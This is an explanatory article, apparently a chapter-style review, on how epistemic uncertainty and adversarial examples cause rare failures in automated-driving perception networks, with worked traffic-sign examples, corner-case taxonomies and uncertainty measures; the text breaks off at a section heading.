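# Epistemic uncertainty and adversarial examples as causes of rare failures in deep-learning perception

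## Perception networks, corner cases and two causes of failure

Perception models are neural networks that turn sensor data into labels, boxes or masks for the things in a scene. Automated vehicles use them to read signs, find pedestrians and mark out the road from data collected by cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. On familiar input, the best models match or beat people at some narrow tasks. But they occasionally fail on inputs that a person would handle easily, and sometimes the cause is the model rather than the weather, the sensor or the traffic.

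Researchers in automated driving describe two causes of rare perception failures. The training data may have contained nothing like the input, so the model's output is close to a guess. This is called high epistemic uncertainty. Alternatively, the input may be an adversarial example, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead the model.

### What a perception model receives and returns

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three, usually between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so an image of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 numbers. The network passes these through many layers of simple arithmetic that use its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. The output is another set of numbers, whose meaning depends on the task.

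In classification, the network returns one score for each class on a fixed list, and the highest score decides the label of the whole image. In object detection, the network also locates objects by returning rectangular boxes, each with a class and a score. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär et al., 2019) uses a segmentation network with 19 classes, including road, sky, person and bicycle. The network returns 19 scores for each pixel, and the class with the highest score goes into the mask. Instance segmentation also separates one pedestrian from the next. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen et al., 2021) lists it alongside the other driving tasks.

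The list of classes is normally closed. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis et al., 2021) points out that a standard segmentation network cannot label an object as "none of the known categories". Its test images show stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps lying on the road. A network with the 19 street classes has to assign each pixel of a sleigh to one of those classes, such as road, car or person.

A classifier that distinguishes only two traffic signs, the German 30 km/h sign and the German no-passing sign, is a convenient small example. Both signs are round and white with a red rim, but one shows the number 30 and the other shows two cars side by side. They are classes 1 and 9 in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection, according to the class list in *Defuse* (2021). *MicronNet* (2018) lists 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of 43 sign types in the collection.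 Each image shows one sign, at sizes from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. Developers usually crop the image to the sign and rescale it; *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) used squares of 48 by 48 pixels.

People label 98.8% of the signs in this benchmark correctly, and the best network in *MicronNet*'s comparison reaches 99.7%. On the test set, people make roughly 150 errors and the network makes roughly 38. Every test image is an unaltered photograph of one of the 43 listed sign types, so the network's score doesn't measure how well it handles other signs or altered ones.

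### Training and the softmax score

Developers fit a perception model to labelled data, which are pairs of an input and the correct answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the general scheme. A loss function assigns each prediction a number, which is large when the prediction disagrees with the label. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters in many small steps to lower the average loss over the training pairs. Developers want a low average loss over all the inputs the model will meet in use, but they cannot compute it because they do not have those inputs. They assume that the training pairs are a fair sample of them. Even when this assumption holds, the parameters that do best on the sample will normally differ somewhat from those that would do best in use. When it does not hold, the model receives out-of-distribution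 inputs, drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss in use.

The scores of a classifier come out of a last step that goes by the name of softmax. The network first computes one raw number per class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes every score positive and makes the scores sum to one. Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for "30 km/h" and 1 for "no passing". Their exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, and the softmax scores are 0.95 and 0.05. (Some authors, including Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reserve the term "softmax score" for the largest of these values.)

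The formula only compares the classes on the list with one another, so a score of 0.95 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the sign is a 30 km/h sign. Raw numbers of −4 and −7 would give the same 0.95, since only the difference between them counts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs to which EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier, gave wrong labels with high scores: "typewriter keyboard" (83.14%) and "stone wall" (87.63%).

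### Corner cases

Engineers use "corner case" loosely for a rare, task-relevant input or situation on which a perception model is likely to fail. Breitenstein and colleagues collected examples such as a bear standing in the middle of a residential street, a tree blown across the road by a storm, and a person stepping out from behind a parked construction trailer.

In 2019, Bolte and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of a corner case and proposed their own. They defined it as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable, but it rarely matters for driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically belongs to a relevant class, but may be too far from the vehicle's path to count. An unusual event that the system does predict poses no great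 problem, because the vehicle can react to it. Prediction here means that a second network computes the next video frame from the preceding ones. The difference between the computed frame and the real one measures how unexpected the scene is.

Breitenstein and colleagues adopted this definition two years later. It works well for moving traffic but less well for misread signs, because a sign stands still and its appearance in the next frame is comparatively easy to compute. Bolte and colleagues also counted only mobile classes as relevant in their framework, such as persons, riders, motorcycles and bicycles. Their list of 19 classes includes "traffic sign", but they did not count it as relevant.

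*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) starts from the dataset instead of the scene and treats corner cases as inputs from regions of the training distribution with few examples. Rare sign types fit that description. Adversarial examples are harder to place, since an attacker can start from one of the most common images in the dataset. Corner-case taxonomies from 2021 onward already had a separate layer for failures that arise from the model.

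### An unknown sign and an altered sign

Suppose a car with the two-class sign reader approaches a triangular sign that warns of ice. The training data contained no such sign and the classifier has no class for it, but it still returns two scores that sum to one. If the raw numbers differ by three, one of the scores is 0.95, and the vehicle may register a speed limit that does not exist, even though nobody has tampered with the sign or the system. The developers could fix this particular fault by collecting pictures of ice warnings and adding a class for them. The same kind of failure can also happen with a sign that does have a class, for example if a no-passing sign has a yellow face and all the training signs had white ones.

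Suppose instead that the car approaches an ordinary 30 km/h sign, of a kind that appears in many training pictures, but somebody has added a small pattern to it. A driver still reads "30" and may not notice the change, but the classifier returns "no passing". This is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model errs while a person still recognises it correctly. The attacker chooses the pattern for its effect on the network's output.

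*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes digital tests in which a simulated light pattern on stop signs and German 30 km/h signs caused several sign classifiers to give wrong labels, including "No Passing". The researchers tried patterns 10, 20 and 30 cm across. The largest covered much of the 30 km/h sign, so it was not a small change. Text classifiers can fail in a similar way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a classifier rated as negative, but rated as positive after someone replaced a single "this" with "that".

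More pictures of plain 30 km/h signs would not obviously help against the altered sign, because the training data already has plenty of them. Only experiments can show whether a measure of missing knowledge would still detect the alteration.

### Missing knowledge and noise

Uncertainty about a prediction can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Even the best model of a coin toss can only give probabilities for heads and tails. A person who knows no Swahili and has to say whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" may be just as undecided, but a dictionary would resolve that uncertainty.

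For the sign reader, a blurred sign corresponds to the coin. At a great distance, the number 30 and the two cars may both shrink to the same grey smear. If half of all such smears in the training data are 30 km/h signs, the correct scores are 0.5 and 0.5, and ten thousand more smears would not change them. The ice warning, or the no-passing sign with the yellow face, corresponds to the Swahili word. The photograph can be perfectly sharp, but the sign reader lacks training data, and a few hundred labelled pictures might be enough.

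A score of 0.5 can therefore have either origin, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote a comparison with weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, but on another day she may be very uncertain about her best estimate of 20% because she lacks data.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Uncertainty about the blurred sign is irreducible only if the input is limited to that one photograph, because a second photograph from ten metres closer would resolve it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap when the data has one feature and separate when it has two. They also use "epistemic" broadly, to cover doubt about the right type of model as well as doubt about how well training has fitted it. According to the review *Machine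 Learning* (2025), machine-learning researchers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean uncertainty about the parameters after training, which more training data would reduce.

### Four measures

**Calibration** is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct predictions. When a well-calibrated classifier labels signs with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are correct. The expected calibration error, a common summary figure, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an error of 0.094, or about nine percentage points, for ConvNeXt, a recent network. ConvNeXt correctly classified 86.2% of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by a constant before the softmax step,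 reduced the error to 0.016. With a constant of 2, the sign reader's 0.95 would become 0.82.

Sources disagree about whether networks are usually overconfident or underconfident. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the error as mostly overconfidence. Hekler and colleagues found overconfidence in older networks but underconfidence in the three recent ones they tested, at least on images like those in the training data. They tested few models, none of them on traffic scenes, so developers have to measure the direction of the error for their own network. Corrections made on familiar data may also fail on unfamiliar data. Under the two strongest levels of image corruption, every correction method Hekler and colleagues tried left EVA, one of the recent networks, worse calibrated than it was without correction.

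**IoU**, or intersection over union, is the overlap between a predicted region and the true one, divided by their joint area. If a sign and its predicted box each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the joint area is 150 pixels and the IoU is 0.33. IoU can be low even when the error matters little on the road. In an example from Chan and colleagues, one rectangle laid across two neighbouring obstacles covers nearly all of both but scores only 0.50. The adjusted version of IoU they use gives it 0.99.

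**AUROC** and **FPR95** rate detectors that score how abnormal each input is. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of its targets. A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms at that threshold. Liang and colleagues took a network trained on ten classes of small photographs and tested how well its largest softmax score separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%. Their own method improved these to 99.1% and 4.3%.

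Readers comparing FPR95 values need to check which class was the target. Liang and colleagues treat familiar images as the target, so their 34.7% is the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar. In road scenes the target is usually the anomaly, and *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) defines FPR95 as the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. By that measure, *OoDDINO* (2025), a system for finding unknown objects in street images, reports 7.8% on the anomaly track of the benchmark by Chan and colleagues. In a frame with two million normal pixels, that would be 156,000 wrongly flagged pixels. On the obstacle track, where only the road surface counts, it reports 0.06%, or 1,200 pixels in two million.

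## How corner cases caused by the model differ from those in the data

A description of the sensor, the scene or the course of events is enough to identify a data-level corner case, such as a bear on a residential street. A method-layer corner case arises from the model's training, its architecture or its sensitivity to small input changes. For example, a 30 km/h sign with a small added pattern may look unremarkable until a particular network misclassifies it. Researchers first built taxonomies of the data and added the model later, and some inputs now fit more than one category.

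### From five camera levels to a method layer

Breitenstein and colleagues introduced a taxonomy of corner cases in camera images in 2020 and extended it with examples in 2021. Its five levels are ordered from the cases that should in theory be easiest to detect to the hardest. Another extension in 2021 grouped similar levels into three layers and added LiDAR and radar.

| Level (2020) | What is unusual | Examples | Layer (2021) |
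|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The values in the image | Dead pixels; glare from a low sun | Sensor |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | Heavy snow; driving on the left in Britain | Content |
| Object | A thing in the scene | A lion; a person with a wheeled walking frame | Content |
| Scene | The place or number of known things | A car parked on the sidewalk; a demonstration | Content |
| Scenario | The course of events over several frames | A car that changes lanes without signalling | Temporal |

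The sensor layer has a hardware level for broken equipment and a physical level for outside influences. *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, a 2022 paper on describing driving scenarios, lists examples by sensor. A camera can have a broken or dirty lens, and a radar unit can have low voltage or interference.

Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples so that others could stage and record them, and most of the examples can be described without reference to a model. The scenario level is an exception because it separates dangerous situations that the training data covered, such as overtaking a cyclist, from those it did not. Their list counts joining a freeway as a "novel scenario" because the example's training data contained lane changes and turns but no freeway entry. With a dataset that included freeway entries, the same manoeuvre would not be a corner case. Their list also includes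 a rush-hour traffic jam as an unusual quantity of known objects. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that existing systems from BMW and Daimler drive autonomously only in traffic jams.

The 2021 extension also added the method layer, which covers corner cases caused by the chosen method, the model and its architecture. The extension lists two causes, epistemic uncertainty and adversarial examples. Architecture matters because every network has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, which influences which inputs it fails on.

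In *What Does Really Count?*, Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) describe the older levels as "external" corner cases, which occur in the world, and the method layer as "internal" ones, which come from malfunctions in the software. Their example of an internal case is a false negative, such as a pedestrian the network misses. But a false negative is a symptom that either water on the lens or a gap in the training data can cause.

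In *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) distinguish corner cases by who identifies them. Experts can describe those in the sensor, content and temporal layers, while method-layer cases appear when a model reaches its limits, for instance because its training data was incomplete. They note that DeepXplore, a testing tool that automatically generates inputs on which networks fail, cannot describe what it has generated. Their categories still overlap, because they place a pedestrian in a costume at the object level but attribute the difficulty to such objects being rare or absent in the training data, which is also how they explain method-layer failures.

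An alternative taxonomy, *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023), sorts corner cases by cause from the start. It describes them in terms of how the network's performance relates to the data available during development and validation.

### Input, model and deployment

A 2024 revision of the taxonomy divided the method layer into three levels that follow the stages of building a model. The input level covers problems with the data, including wrong labels, rare classes, noise and ambiguity. The model level covers the effects of architecture and epistemic uncertainty. The deployment level covers mismatches between the conditions a model was built for and those it runs in.

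The revision puts adversarial examples at the input level, next to noisy data and separate from epistemic uncertainty. This placement makes sense as a record of where the change enters the system, but it is less helpful for explaining the failure, because an attacker's pattern depends on the network and sensor noise does not. According to the revision, a deliberate attack also may not count as a classic corner case. Classic corner cases happen by accident, and their rarity gives some indication of how often a vehicle will meet them, whereas an attacker can choose when to produce an altered sign.

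The deployment level overlaps with the older domain level. If a network was trained only on summer data from a city and snow then falls there, the case belongs to the domain level because the world has changed. If the manufacturer sells the same car in a country where snow is normal, the case belongs to the deployment level because the training data covered too little of the world. According to the revision, the effect is identical and only the origin differs.

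### Corner cases as high expected loss

The same revision proposed a formal definition. In words, a corner case is an input that matters for the task and has high predictive uncertainty, and training on more inputs like it should improve the model. Once this no longer holds, the input becomes a common one.

The formal version multiplies the loss ℓ by a weight w, which measures how much the input matters. A cyclist a few metres ahead gets a larger weight than one far away. For a classifier, the expected weighted loss of an input x is

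L(x) = Σ p(y | x) · w(x, y, c) · ℓ(f\*(x), y)

The sum runs over all classes y. The term p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct label, c is the driving context, and f\*(x) is the answer with the lowest expected loss. The input is a corner case if L(x) exceeds a threshold that the developers choose.

A moving car does not have access to the true probabilities, so it has to use the network's softmax scores instead. Suppose the sign reader gives 0.55 to "30 km/h" and 0.45 to "no passing", and the weight is 1. With 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the expected loss of answering "30 km/h" is 0.45. If the car then approaches the altered 30 km/h sign outside a school, where the weight is 5, the reader wrongly gives 0.98 to "no passing". The chance of an error according to these scores is only 0.02, so the expected weighted loss is 0.10. A threshold of 0.3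 would therefore miss this error, although it would catch the uncertain reading in the first example.

Raising the weight would not solve this, because it would have to exceed 15 for the altered sign to pass the threshold, and then every other sign with the same weight and score would pass too, including those the network reads correctly. Calibration would not solve it either, because even a well-calibrated network is wrong in 2% of its readings at 0.98, and the score does not show which ones. The problem is smaller during testing because developers have the correct labels and can see that the error actually counts as 5.

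The definition's toy example, which has two classes, shows a related difficulty. Without weights, the expected loss is high along the boundary between the classes, where many inputs are ambiguous but are not corner cases. It is low further out, where potentially important cases lie. The weights have to correct this, so someone must already know which regions deserve attention. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann criticise the definition because the weights are ambiguous and the result depends on a specific model.

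*What Does Really Count?* computes a weight for each pixel in segmentation from several criteria, including how crowded the area is with pedestrians and riders, how soon a collision could occur and how unusual the predicted class is at that place in the image. In a schematic example with an ordinary IoU of 0.47, the weighted IoU is 0.46 for a person far away and 0.37 for a person close by, which reflects the danger better. But another criterion is one minus the highest softmax score. Before rescaling, this is 0.45 for a pixel whose highest score is 0.55 and only 0.02 for one whose highest score is 0.98, so confident errors count least under this criterion.

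### Why the best predictor cannot reveal missing knowledge

Replacing the softmax scores with the true probabilities makes the definition worse, because f\* is then the pointwise Bayes predictor, the best possible predictor for each input, and has nothing left to learn.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, set out the mathematics. They split the expected loss of a trained model h at an input x into two parts:

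R(h, x) = A(x) + ER(h, x)

A(x) is the Bayes risk, the expected loss of the pointwise Bayes predictor. It comes from randomness in the labels, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. ER(h, x) is the excess risk, the additional loss of the trained model, and measures epistemic uncertainty. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the Bayes risk does not depend on the model's parameters or architecture.

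*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) applies the same split to 0-1 loss. If the sign reader is given a distant grey smear that turns out to be a 30 km/h sign half the time, the Bayes risk is 0.5. A well-trained reader does no worse than that, so its excess risk is 0. A sharp picture of a no-passing sign with a yellow face has a certain label, so its Bayes risk is 0. If the reader classifies it as a 30 km/h sign, the excess risk is 1.

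Taken literally, the 2024 definition compares only the weighted Bayes risk with the threshold. With a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the smear is a corner case, although more data would not help. The yellow sign has a Bayes risk of 0, so no weight can make it a corner case, even though more data probably would help. The altered 30 km/h sign also has a Bayes risk of 0, because its correct label is still "30 km/h". The formula therefore excludes the two causes that the method layer exists to cover. It also contradicts the verbal version, under which corner cases are inputs where more training examples would improve the model.

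The obvious fix is to use the trained model's risk. Developers could apply the threshold to the weighted excess risk when choosing new training data, and to the total when they want a warning about any likely error. The 2024 revision takes a similar approach when it says that training should concentrate on relevant cases with high epistemic uncertainty. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) splits a deployed predictor's risk into Bayes risk and excess risk, averaging each over all the real-world processes that remain plausible given the training data.

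The repair is difficult to apply because nobody can measure the excess risk from an unlabelled image. Lahlou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's errors, then subtract an estimate of the aleatoric part. Whether such a detector catches the yellow sign depends on how accurate both estimates are for inputs of that kind.

### Corner cases as low density

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann do without losses and weights. In their definition, a new input x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if

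P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two kinds. A semantic corner case has a label that is practically absent from the training data, and part of the image looks new while the image as a whole looks familiar. An aeroplane would be one for a network that has learned from ordinary street scenes. In a covariate corner case the whole image looks new but the label is known, as when fog covers a familiar kind of street.

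The older levels fit into this scheme reasonably well. Pixel and domain cases become covariate, and unknown objects become semantic. The classification of known objects in unusual places depends on the network. A network that relies on location may treat them like unknown objects, but for one that ignores location they are not corner cases. The definition therefore depends partly on the model, although it was supposed to rest on data alone.

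The ice warning from the first section is clearly semantic because the sign reader has no class for it. The yellow no-passing sign is harder to place. Schmidt and his co-authors describe unfamiliar variants of known categories as semantic, but their formula requires a label that is missing from the training data, and "no passing" is present. The covariate kind requires the image as a whole to look new, and one small sign does not do that to a wide street image. The sign can therefore satisfy the general definition without belonging to either kind.

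This definition depends on which data the developers collected, so it does not identify the inputs that the network gets wrong. Foggy streets stop being corner cases once the developers add them to the training data, whether or not the network has learned to handle them. An oddly painted van may have a density near zero, and so count as a corner case, even though the network labels it correctly.

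The difference is greatest for a training image with barely visible changes. A finite set of images gives zero probability to every image that is not an exact copy of one of them, so a usable density estimate has to spread the probability over similar images, and the result depends on what counts as similar. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 6,912 numbers in a 48 by 48 pixel training image of a 30 km/h sign by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. The Euclidean distance from the original, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, is about 166. Brightening the original by 10 steps moves it about 831. A density estimate that tolerates ordinary changes in brightness would give the attacker's image almost the same density as the original, so the image would not be a corner case in the data even if the network misread it.

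Distances can also be measured between the network's internal representations of images, as Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann do in one of their detectors. A successful pattern could move the picture's representation far from that of the original, perhaps in among those of genuine no-passing signs. The representation and the correct label, "30 km/h", would then each be familiar, and only their combination would be missing from the training data. P(x, y) would be near zero, but neither the semantic nor the covariate condition would hold. A car could not check P(x, y) on the road, because it does not have the correct label.

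### Four signs and three questions

Neither definition cleanly separates corner cases caused by the data from those caused by the model. Three practical questions are more useful to a developer who has to repair a failure. The answers below follow from how each failure arises, not from experiments.

| Input | Would a person find it unusual? | Would another model trained on the same data fail? | Would more such data cure the failure? |
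|---|---|---|---|
| Sign seen through a wet lens | Yes | Probably | Only if the sign is still legible |
| Foreign sign | Depends on the person | Probably | Usually, with a new class if needed |
| Known sign in an odd place | Yes | Depends on how it uses location | Only if the model sees the surroundings |
| Sign with a small adversarial change | Usually not | Sometimes | Partly |

Water on the lens distorts the light before it reaches any network, so installing a different network may change little. Training on wet-lens pictures can help when the number on a sign is blurred. If a drop covers the number completely, the information is gone, and a second sensor or a wiper would be more useful. Bogdoll and colleagues similarly suggest that the system could rely more on LiDAR or radar when there is glare. But missing knowledge can also contribute to wet-lens failures, since a network trained only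 on clean pictures may fail even when the drops hardly obscure the sign.

The foreign sign fits the most categories. A no-passing sign with a yellow background is ordinary to a Swedish driver, and only its absence from the training data makes it a corner case. It belongs to the domain level because the location has changed, and to the model level because the network lacks knowledge. It also fits the deployment level because the developers built the network for other roads.

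A second network trained on the same pictures would have the same gap in its training data, though it might still classify the sign correctly if it relied more on shape than colour. More pictures of yellow signs would reduce what Hüllermeier and Waegeman call approximation uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how well training has fitted the model. The ice warning is closer to what they call model uncertainty, because a network with only two classes can't give the right answer, however many pictures it is trained on.

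A 30 km/h sign printed on the back of a truck would be an example of a sign in an odd place. The sign reader receives only the cropped sign and correctly classifies it as "30 km/h", but the limit does not apply to the car behind. The literature has a similar example in which a detector finds a person in an advertisement on the side of a car. Training on more crops would not help, because a crop of the truck's sign can look exactly like a crop of a real one. The developers would have to include the surroundings in the network's input.

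When a small adversarial change makes one network misread a sign, another network trained on the same images may still read it correctly, because attacks made for one model only sometimes work on another. Training on altered images can help against similar changes, but an attacker with access to the retrained network can compute new ones.

Some attacks are easy to see, however. A person would find a sign under the largest light pattern from the first section unusual, and an expert could classify it at the object level as a traffic sign with a bright patch. That description would be accurate but would not explain why this patch causes an error when another of the same size and brightness might not.

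## How missing knowledge leads to confident errors

A sign classifier that was never trained on ice warnings misreads one because of a gap in what it has learned. Epistemic uncertainty measures that gap. The vehicle could use a good estimate of it to decide when to slow down or consult another sensor, although the estimate would not correct the label. The softmax score is a poor substitute because it can be high even for the kinds of input the network has learned least about.

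### Approximation uncertainty and model uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide the gap between the predictor that training produces, ĥ, and the best possible predictor, f\*, into two parts. Approximation uncertainty concerns the distance between ĥ and h\*, the best predictor that the chosen type of model can express, and it shrinks as training data grows. Model uncertainty concerns the distance between h\* and f\*, and more data does not reduce it.

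If the developers build the sign reader as a single weighted sum of pixel values, even the best weights will make errors when signs appear at different sizes and angles, so most of the problem is model uncertainty. A deep network can express a much better rule, but after training on only twenty pictures it may be far from that rule, and this gap is approximation uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that deep networks are so flexible that h\* is practically equal to f\*. Model uncertainty then almost disappears, but approximation uncertainty tends to be high, especially where data is sparse. They illustrate the effect of flexibility with rectangles that separate two classes of points in a plane, one inside and the other outside. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, every rectangle that fits the training points may put a new point in the same class. If tilted rectangles are also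 allowed, some of those that fit will contain the new point and others will not.

This argument assumes that the list of classes and the source of the data stay fixed. That assumption fails in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, where somebody swaps one coin for another or a toss can suddenly come out as "invalid". The ice warning is like the invalid toss because the sign reader has no class for it, so flexibility does not remove model uncertainty on an open road.

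### From a gap in the data to a high score

Training puts no direct constraint on the output for inputs outside the training data. Many settings of the parameters fit the training pairs about equally well but disagree elsewhere. For the no-passing sign with a yellow face, one setting may respond to the shapes of the cars and another to the white background of the usual sign. Training returns one setting, and its score contains no trace of the alternatives. (Deep ensembles train several networks in order to expose such disagreement.)

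The network then processes the unfamiliar image with the same arithmetic as any other. An ordinary classifier has no step that compares the input with the training images, so it extrapolates without any warning. Finally, the softmax step gives the known classes scores that sum to one.

*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) describes this forced choice in networks trained on ImageNet. The test images showed microscope views and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art with geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class, and the networks spread the images over many unrelated labels. A researcher would notice this scatter across a whole folder of rangoli images, but a car that passes one unfamiliar sign gets only one label, so it can't detect the error in the same way.

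### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

Extrapolation has a provable effect on the score in one common family of networks, those built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every raw number is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

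Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, follow an input x outwards by multiplying it by a growing factor α. The network's linear regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one, where each class's raw score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The raw score with the highest rate rises further and further above the others, so the softmax score of that class approaches one.

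A sign reader with only two inputs, z₁ and z₂, shows the effect. Suppose its raw numbers in the outermost region are z₁ + 0.5z₂ for "30 km/h" and 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5 for "no passing". The scores change as follows, starting from the input (1, 1).

| α | Raw number, "30 km/h" | Raw number, "no passing" | Difference | Softmax score, "30 km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
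| 7 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 7 | 0.999 |

The calculation uses no more information about signs in the last row than in the first. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 would halve the differences, but the score would still reach 0.999 at α = 29.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outermost region. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly for the highest rate. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the weights very weak for a normally trained network. They also prove that the result does not hold for all classifiers. In a radial basis function network, the raw numbers depend on the distance to the training points and fade to zero far away from them, so the scores become nearly equal.

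The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and α cannot grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on images of random noise. For networks trained on four small image collections, the median factor needed to reach a score of 99.9% ranged from 1.5 to 28.1. Most of the scaled images had values outside the permitted range, so the researchers also clipped them back to it. Each network still gave at least 98.7% of the clipped images a score above 95%. But the clipped images are unusual, because at a factor of 8.1, the median for one network, about 88% of the values in a noise image end up at the maximum. The closest equivalent on a road may be a badly overexposed picture.

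The same networks gave less extreme scores to ordinary unfamiliar images. A network trained on handwritten digits gave handwritten letters an average top score of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for digits. A network trained on ten classes of small photographs gave pictures of house numbers an average of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for its own test images. Equal scores across ten classes would be 0.10 each. Although the average drops, many unfamiliar images still score high enough to be mistaken for familiar ones.

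Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove this high confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a specially constructed extra class. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

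### When an unfamiliar input looks familiar inside the network

A photograph of an ice warning is not far from the training data in this sense, because its pixel values are ordinary and it has the same red rim and white background as many known signs. A different mechanism, feature collapse, can explain a confident error on it.

A classifier condenses the image into a shorter list of internal numbers, called features, before it computes the raw numbers. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which the classifier maps unfamiliar inputs to regions of feature space that familiar inputs occupy. The later layers then receive nearly the same numbers for both and cannot distinguish them. Methods that measure distance or density in feature space can miss unfamiliar inputs for the same reason.

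Training encourages this because it rewards only distinctions between known classes. The German no-passing sign shows one red car and one black car, while the number on the 30 km/h sign is black. Suppose the sign reader has learned to look only for red in the middle of the sign, which separates its two classes perfectly. The ice warning has a black symbol in the middle, so its features match those of a 30 km/h sign. Its triangular outline would distinguish it, but every training sign was round, so training did not reward the network for keeping information about the outline.

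*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) relates the problem to neural collapse, a pattern that other researchers found in deep classifiers late in training. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for C classes span only C − 1 dimensions. All 43 sign types in the German benchmark would span 42 dimensions. A fully collapsed two-class reader has only one dimension, which runs from "30 km/h" to "no passing" and has no separate direction for "neither". The paper reports a particularly severe loss of dimensions in networks trained on images from a single domain.

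Standard tests of accuracy do not reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks on two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. The ordinary network gave both classes strongly correlated features, yet it classified the points as well as the others did. Test accuracy depends on the distinctions between known classes, and a network can preserve those while losing other information about its inputs.

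One remedy is to require the features to preserve distances between inputs, within limits:

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d_F(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

Here φ(x) is the list of features for input x, d is a distance between inputs, and d_F is a distance between features. The lower limit K_L prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit K_U prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) enforces these limits by capping how much each layer can amplify differences between its inputs and by adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. This gave nearly ideal uncertainty estimates on a toy dataset. In the experiments of *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*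 (2023), such constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input from the features did not prevent collapse.

The remedy also depends on the choice of d. If d is plain pixel distance, brightening a 30 km/h sign by 10 steps moves it a long way, as the previous section showed. The constraint would then make the network preserve differences in lighting as well as the difference between a circle and a triangle.

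### Accidental cues

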